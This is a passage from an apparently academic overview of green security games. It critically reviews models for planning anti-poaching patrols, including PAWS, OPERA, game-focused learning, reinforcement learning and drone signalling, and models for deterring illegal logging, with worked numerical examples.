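| 1 year | 1 year | −0.306 | −26% |

The last column converts β into the effect of one more unit of past patrol effort, on Xu and colleagues' normalised scale. When they added past effort in the surrounding cells to the model, its coefficient was positive (0.696 for the eight nearest cells), while β was −0.098. They conclude that patrols deter poachers from a cell and displace them to nearby ones.

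The displacement figure is too large to take literally. In the formula, one more unit of effort in a cell cuts the odds of detection there by 9% the next time and doubles them in each of the eight cells around it. Displacement alone could not cause this, because too few poachers would leave the patrolled cell to explain the increase in the eight around it. The exact sizes of these effects depend on how the researchers scaled effort in the surrounding cells, but something other than displacement probably accounts for most of the coefficient.

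The most likely candidate is that rangers go where they expect poaching. If they hear that a gang is active in a valley, they search it for a month, and the next month they are likely to find snares throughout it, including in cells they had not reached before. Past effort nearby then predicts poaching even though it didn't cause any. The formula's attractiveness term should account for places that are always popular with poachers, but not for hotspots that come and go. Within a single cell, this habit would push β upwards, so it may hide some real deterrence.

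β could be negative without any deterrence for two other reasons. Rangers might patrol more during an unusually bad month, after which poaching returns to normal by itself. The regression's outcome is also what rangers found rather than what poachers set, so removing snares in May could reduce the number found in June even if poachers set just as many.

Snare removal alone could produce an effect of about the right size. Suppose poachers ignore patrols and set ten new snares a month in every cell, and each snare lasts two months unless rangers remove it. If rangers searched a cell twice last month and found 20% of the snares each time, as in the Cambodian experiment, they removed 36% of last month's snares. The cell now holds 16.4 snares, compared with 20 in an unsearched cell, so a patrol will find 18% fewer there even though poachers haven't changed their behaviour.

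### Clearing a cell and keeping it clear

Records from Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda help separate removal from deterrence. In *Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?*, Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues (2018) analysed ten years of data covering 17,785 patrols and 39,463 signs of poaching, such as snares and camps. For each square-kilometre cell, their occupancy model estimates the yearly probability that poaching disappears if it was present and that it appears if it was absent.

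Patrols strongly affected the chance that poaching would disappear from a cell within a year, which was 7% with no visits and rose steadily with more. But the number of visits had no discernible effect on the chance that poaching would appear in a clean cell, which averaged 40% a year. If patrols frightened poachers away, heavily patrolled cells should stay clean more often. It seems more likely that rangers clear out snares and camps, and perhaps arrest the people who use a particular cell, while others keep arriving as before.

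Moore and colleagues nevertheless interpret their results as support for deterrence. They point out that poaching was less common near ranger posts, although posts and patrols may also have been easier to set up in places that poachers liked less.

The difference affects how much patrols can achieve. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the long-run share of cells with poaching if patrols only cleared cells and poaching kept appearing in clean ones at the average rate.

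| Visits per cell per year | Chance that poaching disappears | Long-run share of cells with poaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 85% |
| 10 | 12% | 77% |
| 20 | 20% | 67% |
| 50 | 57% | 41% |

Rangers visited the average cell about 11 times a year. Fifty visits everywhere would take more than four times as much patrolling and still leave poaching in two cells out of five. (Xu and colleagues cite this study for the claim that rangers remove about 10% of snares, but the 10% is the chance that one visit detects poaching in a cell where it occurs.)

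### Looking for deterrence in patrol data

Park managers often use a simpler method than an occupancy model. They plot snares found per unit of patrol effort against patrol effort and take a downward slope as a sign of deterrence. *Detecting deterrence from patrol data* (Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2019) used simulations to show why this is unreliable. If a park expands its patrols over several years while demand for bushmeat happens to fall, the plot slopes downwards even if no poacher has noticed the patrols.

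Dobson and colleagues instead plot the change in patrol effort from one period to the next against the change in the find rate that follows. Unrelated slow trends in the two then mostly cancel out, and a downward slope means that the find rate tends to drop just after patrols increase. They tested both plots on simulated parks where deterrence cut poaching by up to 20% or not at all, while poaching also rose or fell by up to 50% for other reasons. The plot of changes identified deterrence reliably, provided the analyst knew roughly how long poachers took to react.

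Dancer, Keane and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data*, tried the method on 7,082 real patrols in four parks in Africa and Southeast Asia. Since nobody knew how quickly poachers react, they used periods of 14, 28 and 42 days. They counted snares and people separately because people leave no record that lasts as long as a snare, which can stay in the forest for months. After patrolling increased, snaring fell in one park and the presence of people fell in two others.

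The results for people are useful because removing snares can't explain them, though arrests might. But the evidence is thin. Four parks, three period lengths and two kinds of sign make 24 tests, of which about one would be significant by chance. Each of the three effects appeared at only one period length, which was different for each effect. In the park where snaring fell, there was no effect at all over 14 days, and the slope over 42 days pointed the other way. Two of the three effects also disappeared when the researchers counted every snare or person instead of the cells where rangers saw any.

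The estimated effects are also implausibly large. In one park, patrolling one more percentage point of the area predicted a drop in sightings of people that exceeded the average sighting rate. Dancer and colleagues call their findings weak support for deterrence. They add that they can't tell from the plots whether poachers gave up or instead moved outside the patrolled area, waited a few weeks or switched from snares to guns.

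Earlier evidence on whether patrols deter poachers is also mixed. Studies in Sumatra, Rwanda and Uganda reported deterrence, while others in South Africa and Tanzania did not find it. Deterrence may really vary from place to place, because poachers have little to fear where there are few rangers or where courts rarely punish those who are caught. But the studies also covered different periods and used different signs of poaching, so it is hard to tell whether the results differ because of the poachers or the methods.

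Sabi Sand provides better data than most parks because rangers rarely miss a dead rhino. Poachers there responded to some risks. They killed fewer rhinos near tourist lodges and main roads, where visitors often report anything suspicious, and they usually left the reserve close to where they had entered. Their hotspots moved, but slowly. Between August 2019 and October 2021, they killed ten rhinos in an area of about 60 square kilometres and seven in the rest of the reserve, which is nearly nine times as large. In another area, they killed no rhinos for 881 days but killed 45 over the rest of the study.

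Kuiper and colleagues doubt that changes in patrols caused these shifts, because the clusters were too large and lasted too long. Reserve staff suggest that poachers moved when the reserve identified the rangers who were helping them. If so, these poachers adapted to what they knew about patrols, but over years, and a new monthly roster would have made little difference to them.

### If poachers do not react

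A leader-follower game assumes that the followers, here the poachers, respond to what the rangers do. If poachers set their snares in the same places regardless of patrols, the defender gains nothing by committing to a plan or being unpredictable. She then has a search problem, in which she needs to forecast where the snares are and use her limited patrol time where it will remove the most.

Even if no poacher is watching, the difficulty of finding snares can be a good reason to divide patrols among many cells. Suppose cell A contains ten snares and cell B contains five, the patrol can walk 6 km, and each kilometre finds 26% of the snares that remain in that cell. The patrol removes the most snares by walking about 4.2 km in A and 1.8 km in B, because once it has found many of the snares in A, the next kilometre finds more in B.

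When one patrol fully protects a cell, as in the two-cell game, the best plan depends on whether the poacher reacts to patrols. If the SUQR poacher goes to cell A 66% of the time regardless of the patrols, guarding A every day is best. If he reacts to them, covering A 81.5% of the time is best.

| Defender's loss | He never reacts | He reacts to the current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A every day | 0.68 | 1.76 |
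| Cover A 81.5% of the time | 1.29 | 1.44 |

In this game, the defender loses 0.61 if she wrongly assumes that the poacher reacts, but only 0.32 if she wrongly assumes that he does not. The balance would be different with other payoffs or a more cautious poacher. It also shifts with time, because a poacher who reacts late fits the left-hand column for the first month and the right-hand column after that.

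## Turning an attacker model into patrol routes

In the two-cell game, the patrol can easily achieve 81.5% coverage of A by going there on about four days in five. In a park, a patrol leaves from a post, walks through a series of cells and has to get back in time. Each route covers all the cells along it, so a planner who calculates the ideal coverage for each cell may find that no set of routes produces it.

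Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Deploying PAWS* (2016), give an example with four cells and a base camp in cell 1. There are three routes, each covering cell 1 and one other cell. Since a patrol covers two cells a day, it looks as if it could cover all four cells half the time. But every trip to cell 2, 3 or 4 also uses up time in cell 1, and covering those three cells half the time each would take one and a half patrols a day. Any mix of the routes satisfies this inequality:

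- coverage of cell 1 ≥ coverage of cell 2 + coverage of cell 3 + coverage of cell 4

A single daily patrol therefore covers cell 1 every day and, if it visits the other cells equally often, covers each of them one day in three. The first version of PAWS chose how much to cover each cell without considering routes, so it could recommend plans that nobody could carry out.

### What the first patrols ran into

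Fang and colleagues tested that version for three days in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in spring 2014 and on a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest that November. In Uganda, one suggested route crossed a body of water, so the rangers had to walk along the shore. In Malaysia, the program drew straight lines between one-kilometre cells, and its route led north over ground that was far too steep, so the team went northwest, where the slope was gentler.

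Earlier work on security games had left out terrain. The researchers joined some patrols and saw how much ridgelines and streams matter. Tigers and some other mammals travel along them, so poachers set traps there. Rangers also find them easier to walk along than slopes.

### The 2016 planner, step by step

The redesigned planner first builds what Fang and colleagues call a street map. It keeps the one-kilometre cells as targets but divides each into 400 squares, 50 metres on a side. It marks which squares are easy to walk through, such as those on ridgelines and old patrol tracks, and which are impassable, such as lakes. It then chooses access points, which are mostly easy squares on the edges of cells but also include camps and mountain tops, and connects those within each cell by the paths that take the least effort.

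The planner measures effort as the equivalent distance on flat ground. On gentle slopes it uses a hikers' rule of thumb that adds 8 km for every kilometre climbed, with some corrections. A 2 km path that climbs 500 metres therefore counts as 6 km, more than half the daily limit of 10 km. The planner uses a separate formula for slopes of 20 degrees or more and excludes anything steeper than 30 degrees. It also adds distance to paths that leave the ridgelines and other preferred features.

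On average, a patrol could reach about 9,000 of the small squares from its camp, spread over 23 cells. The street map reduces these squares to 194 access points, but there are still about a trillion possible routes.

The poacher in the model knows the coverage and picks one cell by SUQR. The value of a cell depends on its animals, and whatever the poacher gains, the rangers lose. Because nobody knows exactly where the animals are, the planner gives each payoff a range, which is narrower where rangers have patrolled more, and looks for the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. It finds the plan by repeating these steps:

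- Calculate the best coverage for each cell, ignoring routes.
- Check whether some mix of routes produces that coverage.
- If none does, find an inequality that the coverage violates, add it to the problem and start again.
- If one does, stop and return the routes with their probabilities.

In the four-cell example, the first step might produce a proposal to cover every cell half the time. The check would then return the inequality above, which the next proposal would have to satisfy.

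The program cannot list a trillion routes, so it generates them as needed. It starts each route at the camp and repeatedly picks the next access point at random, favoring points that add a lot of value for little walking, until the patrol has to turn back. It builds many such routes and keeps the best. Because this search can miss a useful route, the program may reject a coverage that was achievable, so the final plan is probably good but not guaranteed to be the best.

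The result is a randomised schedule with an average of 12 routes that each have more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen. A human patrol planner uses it to plan a trip of four or five days. The calculated coverage holds only if the planner draws the routes at random with the given probabilities. Always picking the routes that look best on the map changes the coverage and makes the patrols more predictable.

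Rangers found the new routes easier to follow because most of them run along ridgelines. The maps show a 50-metre margin on either side of each route because the contour data are imprecise. Patrol planners also get an elevation chart and a difficulty estimate for each route. They said the most probable routes were close to the ones they would have chosen, which suggests that the routes are practical, but also that the program may mainly save experienced planners time.

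The planner still simplifies by counting a cell as protected if the route passes through enough of it, for example the part that holds half the animals. A patrol that finds one snare in five, as in the Cambodian experiment, protects a cell much less than this rule implies.

### Plugging in any predictor

The 2016 planner depends on SUQR, which did little better than guessing on the records from Queen Elizabeth. Models that forecast better, such as tree ensembles, have no simple formula for a planner to optimise. Xu and Ford addressed this problem in *Optimal Patrol Planning for Green Security Games with Black-Box Attackers* (2017). Their system, OPERA, treats the predictor as a black box, using its predictions without relying on how it produces them.

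Xu and colleagues describe a later planner of this kind. It makes one copy of the park map for each time step. A patrol starts at its post in the first copy, moves to the same cell or a neighbouring one in each following copy, and must be back at the post in the last. The planner represents a randomised plan as one unit of flow through this network, where the amount of flow along each branch is the probability that the patrol takes it. Any flow that obeys these rules is a mix of real routes, so the four-cell problem cannot arise.

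The predictor gives each cell a curve showing the chance that rangers will find poaching there at each level of patrol effort. The planner takes several points on each curve and joins them with straight lines, so that standard optimisation software can compute the flow with the most expected finds. Suppose the chance in one cell is 20% at 2 km of patrol and 26% at 4 km, and in another it is 9% and 17%. With 4 km to allocate, the planner puts 2 km in each cell, which gives 0.29 expected finds, compared with 0.26 if all 4 km went to the first cell.

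Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) write in *AI for Social Impact* that PAWS uses a predictor to estimate the risk, a black-box planner to choose roughly where patrols should go, and the street map to turn this plan into routes that people can walk.

Different mixes of routes can give the same coverage, but some reveal more to a poacher who sees part of a patrol. Suppose a patrol covers two of four cells each day, and every cell should have 50% coverage. The patrol could choose at random each day between two routes, one covering cells 1 and 2 and the other covering cells 3 and 4. But then a poacher who sees rangers in cell 1 knows that cells 3 and 4 are empty. If the patrol instead chooses among all six pairs of cells with equal probability, a poacher who sees rangers in cell 1 knows only that each of the other cells has a one-in-three chance of a visit. OPERA looks for this second kind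 of plan by maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly a plan spreads its probability over many routes. This gives some protection against poachers who watch one part of the park, but none against an informer who knows the whole route.

On data from Queen Elizabeth National Park, OPERA's routes were less predictable than the routes rangers had taken and gave the defender a higher payoff. But nobody had walked the new routes, so the number of finds on them came from a model.

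### What a black box leaves out

If the predictor leaves out how poachers respond to patrols, the planner treats the park as a pure search problem. This mistake led the defender in the two-cell game to guard A every day. Most predictors include patrol effort, but in the planner of Xu and colleagues, each cell's curve depends only on the effort in that cell. If patrols drive ten poachers from one valley into the next, the planner counts ten fewer attacks in the first valley but no increase in the second.

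The objective is another problem, because it counts the attacks that rangers detect and gives no credit for those that patrols prevent. Suppose each kilometre of patrol in a cell has a 26% chance of finding any poaching there, and the chance of an attack is 40% if rangers walk 1 km and 10% if they walk 5 km. The expected number of finds is 0.40 × 0.26 = 0.10 with the short patrol and 0.10 × 0.78 = 0.08 with the long one. The short patrol therefore scores higher, even though the long one cuts the chance of an attack by three quarters. Counting finds is reasonable if patrols work mainly by removing snares, as the Nyungwe data suggest, but it is a poor objective where they work by deterrence.

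Any plan based on old records also fails if poachers change their habits. Gholami, Yadav and colleagues (2019) therefore developed MINION-sm, which adjusts the patrols after each round according to what they find, without using past data to model poachers. Over time, its average shortfall from the best patrol plan in hindsight shrinks towards zero. A second version, MINION, switches between this method and a trained predictor, depending on which has done better. The guarantee of a shrinking shortfall may be weaker for a park than it sounds, because such comparisons usually assume that the same attacks would have happened under any plan, whereas poachers who react to patrols would have attacked elsewhere.

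### Training the model for the plan

All these planners optimise against a finished attacker model. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) argue in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* that the most accurate model does not always give the best plan, because some errors matter much more than others.

In one example, a single patrol protects three targets. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and gets nothing if the patrol stops him. The defender loses 1 if an attack on any target succeeds.

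| Estimated values | Largest error | Coverage the defender chooses | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 (correct) | 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.20 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.38, 0.38, 0.24 | 0.04 | 44%, 44%, 12% | 0.56 |

The second estimate is much less accurate than the third but leads to the ideal plan. (The example relies on a favourable tie. With coverage of 50%, 50% and 0%, all three targets are worth 0.2 to the attacker, and the defender loses 1 if he picks the third.)

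How much an error harms the defender also depends on her own losses, which training a model for accuracy doesn't account for. Suppose two targets are worth 0.6 and 0.4 to the attacker. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 are as inaccurate as estimates of 0.7 and 0.3. If the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, her expected loss is 0.5 with the first pair of estimates and 0.7 with the second. If she instead loses what the attacker gains, her expected loss is 0.30 with the first pair and 0.28 with the second.

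Game-focused learning trains the attacker model to make predictions that lead to good patrol plans. In each round, the program predicts the attacks, calculates the best plan for that prediction, estimates how well the plan would have performed, and adjusts the model to improve the result. The adjustment depends on how a small change in the prediction would change the plan. The program works this out by approximating the optimisation problem near its solution with a simpler quadratic one.

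The hard part is evaluating a plan that the defender has never used. Perrault and colleagues rely on SUQR because it adds the effect of coverage to the effect of a target's other features. Suppose one target had 50% coverage and received 40% of the attacks, while another had 25% coverage and received 60%. With a coverage weight of −4, the first target would receive 64% of the attacks if coverage were equal, because its other features are more attractive. The program can calculate the response to any other coverage in the same way.

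Perrault and colleagues tested the method on the guards-and-treasures data, comparing it with a model trained for accuracy. When they varied the number of attacks in the training data, the method's largest advantage was 28% in games with eight targets and 66% in games with 24. When they varied the number of training games instead, its largest advantage with eight targets was 33%. The advantage with eight targets was only borderline significant. The method's predictions were worse, however, with a cross entropy (a standard measure of prediction error) 2% to 20% higher. In simulations, it made smaller errors on the targets that mattered most to the defender's payoff and larger errors on the rest.

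The two aims diverge most when data are scarce, targets have many features and the attacker values some targets much more than others. In the simulations, the ordinary method caught up as the data grew, because a perfectly accurate model also gives the best plan. It did better than the other method when targets had few features.

The method seems well suited to parks, which have little data and many features, but it requires the coverage weight in advance. Perrault and colleagues say that this weight is easy to learn if the defender tries different plans on the same targets, and in their simulations they gave every method the correct value. In a park, it is one of the hardest numbers to estimate, as CAPTURE's unstable weights showed. With a weight of −1 instead of −4, the first target in the example above would receive 46% of the attacks at equal coverage, not 64%. A program trained on the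 wrong weight would learn to produce plans based on incorrect predictions of where poachers attack.

### Following footprints

In the models described so far, each patrol follows its route to the end, whatever it finds. Real rangers who find fresh footprints are likely to follow them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018) built a game that lets rangers do this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*.

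A poacher enters a grid at a random entry point with a few snares, and a ranger starts from her post. Both move one cell at a time and leave footprints that show their direction, but each can see the other's prints only in the cell where they are standing. The ranger gains points for removing snares and catching the poacher, and loses points when a snare catches an animal. A plan in this game is a rule for what to do after every possible series of observations. Even on a five-by-five grid, a player could need to tell apart more than 10²⁰ situations.

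The researchers' algorithm, DeDOL, begins with a few simple strategies for each side and calculates the best way to mix them. For each side, it then trains a neural network to beat the other side's mix, adds the network to that side's strategies, and repeats. One of the ranger's starting strategies is to walk along the edge of the park until she finds footprints and then follow them. In one simulation against a simple poacher, a trained ranger followed the tracks, caught him, worked out where he had entered, and found a snare near there.

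On a seven-by-seven grid with randomly placed animals, DeDOL scored −0.54 after five days of computing, compared with −4.06 for the starting strategy. On a three-by-three grid, it scored 0.85, below the 1.01 of an established method that runs out of memory on larger games. The scores on the larger grids come from games against a poacher controlled by a trained network, and a poacher with a better strategy could do more damage.

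The game also assumes that the ranger's losses equal the poacher's gains, that both remember everything they have seen, and that there is only one poacher. The ranger therefore knows that any footprints other than her own are his. In a park where villagers also use the paths, she might mistake the footprints of someone collecting firewood for a poacher's.

### Drones that bluff

A drone with a thermal camera can find poachers at night but cannot stop them, though it can flash a light to signal to them that someone has seen them. The 2020 survey by Perrault and colleagues describes a game in which the drone always flashes when a ranger is nearby and sometimes flashes when none is.

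Suppose a ranger is near enough to respond in 20% of cases. A poacher who continues gains 2 if no ranger is near and loses 4 if one is. Without a signal, he expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so he continues. Now suppose the drone flashes every time a ranger is near and half the time when none is. Of every ten poachers it finds, six see a flash, and a ranger is near two of those six. A poacher who sees the light therefore expects 4/6 × 2 − 2/6 × 4 = 0, and he leaves if the drone flashes slightly less than half the time when no ranger is near. The signal then stops about 60% of the attempts, whereas rangers alone would stop 20%. If the drone flashed every time, poachers would learn nothing from the light and would ignore it.

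The scheme prevents more poaching but leads to fewer arrests, because poachers whom rangers could have caught also see the light and leave. It works only if poachers understand the signal and know roughly how often it is a bluff, which they could learn only from many encounters or from each other. The model also assumes a drone detects every poacher within its view. Perrault and colleagues were working on a version without that assumption.

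### Comparing algorithms on public data

Researchers have had trouble comparing planning algorithms because the target values in real security games are rarely public. Many have used random payoffs instead, as Guo, Korzhyk and their colleagues did in their studies of ties and unobserved patrols. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can mislead. If a defender has 100 possible actions and all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, she can expect a payoff of about 0.99 by always choosing the same action. One of so many random outcomes is almost sure to be very good for her, so she hardly needs to randomise.

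GUARD builds games from public records of animal movements. One set of games uses 3,183 positions of six collared elephants in Lobéké National Park, Cameroon, recorded between 2002 and 2007. Another uses about 1.3 million positions of eight elephants in Etosha National Park, Namibia. In a typical Lobéké game, the program divides the area into a seven-by-seven grid, groups the positions into ten targets and assigns higher values to targets where elephants spent more time. Rangers start from three real locations and can take a limited number of steps. In versions where the two sides' payoffs differ, a target near the river is worth more to poachers because they can escape more easily, and each kilometre of patrol can cost the rangers $1.17.

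In one such game where patrols could cover several targets, the defender's best plan mixed nine options, but an average of two or fewer in randomised versions. Compared with her loss of 0.207 in the original game, she lost less (0.035) when the payoffs were entirely random, but more (0.253) when Krever and colleagues kept the map and randomised only the target values.

GUARD's games are still small. Most of the ready-made ones have seven to nine time steps, because the number of routes can exceed a million at eleven. In some settings, no patrol can reach certain targets in time, so the attacker goes there. In the Lobéké experiments with patrol schedules, covering a target reduces the defender's loss by 80%, a figure based on a reported rate of catching poachers. If poachers use snares, this figure overstates how much patrols help, because a search misses most snares.

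GUARD uses real elephant movements, but its poachers are hypothetical. It contains no records of snares or patrols, and in its leader-follower games the attacker knows the defender's plan and responds to it perfectly. Researchers can use it to compare how fast algorithms solve these games and how good their solutions are under those rules. An algorithm that assumes such an attacker will do well on this benchmark even if real poachers in Lobéké know nothing about the patrols.

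## Illegal logging as a different kind of attack

A poacher can hide a snare in a few minutes and go home, but a logger has to stay until he has cut the wood and then bring a heavy load out slowly, usually along a road or river. People who gather fuelwood or make charcoal tend to work inward from the forest edge. A forest defender therefore has to decide how far into the forest to stop people and which routes to watch. Stumps and clearings stay visible for years, sometimes even in satellite images, so the defender may be able to check the damage without relying on what patrols find.

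### How far in it pays to go

Albers (2010), in *Spatial modeling of extraction and enforcement in developing country protected areas*, described forest protection as a game between a park manager and the villagers around the park. Her forest is a circle with villages all along its edge. A villager walks straight towards the centre, turns round at a depth of his choice and collects wood on the way back. Going deeper brings him more wood, but each extra kilometre adds less than the one before and takes at least as much effort. If a patrol catches him on the way out, he loses the whole load but pays no fine. Arnold, Fernandez and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Environmental Crime in Protected Areas Using the Level Set Method*, give his expected profit as:

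- expected profit = (1 − chance of capture on the way out) × value of the load − cost of the trip

An illegal logger's chance of capture is the sum of the patrol density along his route. He knows this density and chooses how deep into the forest to go for the most profit, leaving the forest beyond that depth untouched. The manager distributes a fixed amount of patrolling to minimize that depth.

Small changes in depth matter because the outer rings of a circle contain most of its area. In a circular forest with a radius of 10 km, extraction to a depth of 3 km leaves a core with a radius of 7 km, which is 49% of the forest's area. If patrols reduce the depth to 2 km, the core grows to 64%.

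Suppose that a trip to depth d brings wood worth 12d − d² and costs d² in effort.

| Depth | Value of load | Cost of trip | Profit without patrols | Chance of capture that cuts profit to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 11 | 1 | 10 | – |
| 2 km | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| 2.5 km | 23.75 | 6.25 | 17.5 | 6.3% |
| 3 km | 27 | 9 | 18 | 7.4% |
| 4 km | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0% |

Without patrols, the villager goes 3 km in, because beyond that the extra effort outweighs the value of the extra wood. Patrolling the centre would be a waste, since nobody goes there. The villager would gain only 2 points from the third kilometre while risking a load worth 27, so a 7.4% chance of capture is enough for the manager to hold him at 2 km.

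### Where to put the patrols

Johnson, Fang and Tambe (2012), in *Patrol Strategies to Maximize Pristine Forest Area*, extended this reasoning to every depth. To stop extractors at depth d, the chance of catching someone who goes on to depth x must be at least:

- (profit at x without patrols − profit at d without patrols) ÷ value of the load from x

The patrol that achieves this with the least effort covers a band starting at d. It is densest at the outer edge and thins out towards the centre, because as loggers go deeper, they gain less from each further step and have a larger load to lose. In the example, the band runs from 2 km to about 2.9 km. The risk of capture per kilometre walked is 20% at the outer edge of the band and 7% at 2.5 km.

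Other ways of using the same amount of patrolling achieve much less in this forest:

| Patrol | Depth of extraction | Share untouched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 km | 49% |
| Narrow ring at the forest edge | 2.91 km | 50% |
| Spread evenly over the forest | 2.87 km | 51% |
| Best narrow ring | 2.02 km | 64% |
| Best band | 2.00 km | 64% |

Patrols at the edge catch some people, but the risk of being caught is the same for a short trip as for a long one, so extractors have little reason to turn back early. The edge is also the longest ring to guard. Johnson and colleagues prove that both edge patrols and evenly spread patrols can fail completely. In their example, the forest is enormous, loads grow in proportion to depth, and walking takes no effort. Extractors go all the way to the centre under either patrol, but concentrating the same amount of patrolling on a small disc at the centre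 would keep them out of that disc.

Patrolling a band with varying density is hard for rangers, so Johnson and colleagues also looked for the best narrow ring with constant density. They prove that this ring always increases the radius of the untouched core by at least half as much as the best band does, apart from a small calculation error. In the example above, the ring adds nearly as much as the band.

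The best patrols are inside the untouched forest, so rangers never meet extractors who behave as the model predicts. A manager who judged patrols by arrests would probably move them to the outer 2 km, where rangers would catch extractors but deter few of them.

### Testing the forest model

The model assumes that extractors know the patrol density. Johnson and colleagues argue that many villagers see the patrols and can talk to each other over time. But villagers who stop at 2 km never enter the band, so they would have to learn about it from rangers on their way in or from someone who had gone further. An extractor who has not heard of the band will walk 3 km as before and lose his load about one time in 13.

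The solution also depends on how the extractor breaks a tie. The best band uses just enough patrolling to cancel the gain from each further step, so the extractor expects a profit of 16 at every depth from 2 km to 2.9 km. Johnson and colleagues make the usual assumption that he breaks the tie in the manager's favour and stops at the outer edge. An extractor who sometimes misjudges will go too far more often than he stops short, because he expects a profit of 15.3 at 3.5 km but only 13.5 at 1.5 km. Making the trip to 3 km a full point worse than stopping at 2 km would require an 11% chance of capture, or about 50% more patrolling.

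Extractors also have different travel costs. Suppose a gang with a truck spends half as much as a villager on foot to reach any given depth. Without patrols, it would go 4 km in. The band designed for villagers barely affects the gang, because its much bigger profit outweighs a 7.5% risk. It drives through the band to 3.9 km, leaving 37% of the forest untouched instead of the planned 64%.

Confiscation is a mild punishment. If villagers who were caught also had to pay a fine of 27, the value of a load from 3 km, half the chance of capture would be enough to keep them from going past 2 km. This works only if courts collect the fine. Arnold and colleagues cite a study of poaching in Zambia's Luangwa Valley, which concluded that raising the chance of detection deterred people more than raising the penalty.

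Cartee and Vladimirsky (2020), in *Control-Theoretic Models of Environmental Crime*, point out that a single-round game does not fit a forest that people gradually use up. Suppose villagers have stripped the outer 2 km. A trip to 3 km now costs 9 and brings wood worth only 7, so villagers on foot stay at home. The truck can still profit by going to 4 km, but its load is now worth 12 instead of 32, so it has less to lose. The patrol plan designed for the intact forest therefore no longer suits the depleted one.

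Robinson (2025), in a lecture on *Spatial modeling of extraction and enforcement in developing country protected areas*, notes that extractors can also switch between patches of forest. In the example, patrols cut a villager's profit from 18 to 16, so he will leave for any unguarded forest where he can earn 17. This counts as a success in the model because the other forest isn't included. Robinson also describes a compromise in which the manager allows some extraction in an outer buffer zone and enforces a ring behind it. In the model she loses nothing by this, since her best plan already gives up the outer forest.

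### Real maps, roads and rivers

Few forests are circular, so Arnold and colleagues used real maps, with walking speeds that depend on the slope. They simulated three patrols with the same budget in Yosemite National Park in California. An even patrol left 81% of the park untouched, and a band patrol left 90%. A patrol concentrated where the park boundary bends inward, which gives extractors a shorter way to the centre, left 92%.

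In Arnold and colleagues' model of Kangaroo Island in Australia, doubling an evenly spread patrol reduced the share of the island left untouched from 34.9% to 30.5%. The model assumes that people extract wherever the profit is close to the highest available. The extra patrols evened out profits across the island, so more places met that condition. Cartee and Vladimirsky object that under this rule people always extract somewhere, however heavy the patrols are. In their own model, people go wherever they expect to make a profit, so enough patrolling can stop extraction altogether.

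They also show that a logger's best route out depends on whether ground patrols or aircraft are looking for him. If a ground patrol takes his wood, he can give up hiding and go home the quickest way. If an aircraft spots him, he may not know it until officers arrest him at the park boundary, so he sticks to his original route. The two kinds of patrol often lead to very different routes and leave different parts of the forest untouched.

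*Modeling Illegal Logging in Brazil* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to Roraima, Brazil's northernmost state, where many of the clearings on satellite maps are close to roads and rivers. In the model, loggers set out from any of 15 towns and return to any of them. They travel fastest on highways, at 40% of that speed on rivers, and more slowly still through the forest. A full load cuts their speed by a third in most of the simulations.

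These loggers also choose how long to stay. A longer stay brings more timber but gives patrols more time to spot them. If the load did not slow them down and the trip was worth making, the best stay would be one divided by the daily detection rate, unless they ran out of trees first. At a rate of 5% a day, they would stay 20 days and have a 63% chance of being spotted. Doubling the rate would halve their stay and the amount they cut, but patrols would still spot the same share of loggers at the site.

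Chen and colleagues compared ten ways of allocating the same patrol budget. Patrols concentrated along the highways protected 53% of the forest's value, because they left the most valuable timber, which was far from the highways, exposed. Patrols that took account of both timber value and distance to highways protected up to 91%. Patrols that also took account of the rivers loggers used most still protected 91%, and they cut loggers' expected profit by another 15%.

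These percentages rely on a rough map of timber value. Chen and colleagues had no direct data on value, so they assumed that the forest was most valuable where satellites had recorded the most clearing. They also treated all clearing within 50 km of a major highway as farming, which removes any logging there from the map. If past patrols kept loggers out of a valuable area, the map would understate its value. The comparison also covers only patrols that the researchers designed by hand, so a better patrol may exist. The model assumes that loggers know the patrol strategy exactly, which the researchers write "is likely false in reality".

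### Choosing the team and its routes together

In Madagascar, loggers illegally cut rosewood and ebony, and police, park staff, charities and village volunteers all have an interest in stopping them. Mc Carthy, Tambe and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Illegal Logging*, asked which mix of patrollers to hire and where to send them. These questions need to be answered together because a team's value depends on how well it can cover the routes.

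They represent the area as a network of roads and rivers. A logger picks a path from a village to a stand of valuable trees, and the defender places patrols on stretches of the network. If several patrollers watch the same stretch, the logger gets past only if all of them miss him:

- chance of detection on a stretch = 1 − the product of each patroller's chance of missing him

The chance of getting through the whole path is the product of the chances of getting through each stretch. If he reaches the trees, he gains their value and the defender loses the same amount. If a patrol stops him, both get zero. (In the circular forest, by contrast, he risks capture only on the way out, when he is carrying wood.)

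The Madagascar case has 11 villages and ten logging areas, which local experts helped to value at between 100 and 300 points. Each stretch is 7 to 10 km long. The experts also estimated how well each kind of patrol detects loggers:

| | Daily cost | Detection on a two-stretch patrol | Detection on a three-stretch patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal police officer | 8 | 90% | 80% |
| Volunteer | 5 | 70% | 60% |

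Volunteers score lower because they have to call for backup, which gives loggers time to escape. Two volunteers on the same short patrol detect 91% of loggers for a cost of 10, while one officer detects 90% for a cost of 8. The officer is better value on that patrol, but two volunteers can split up and watch two routes.

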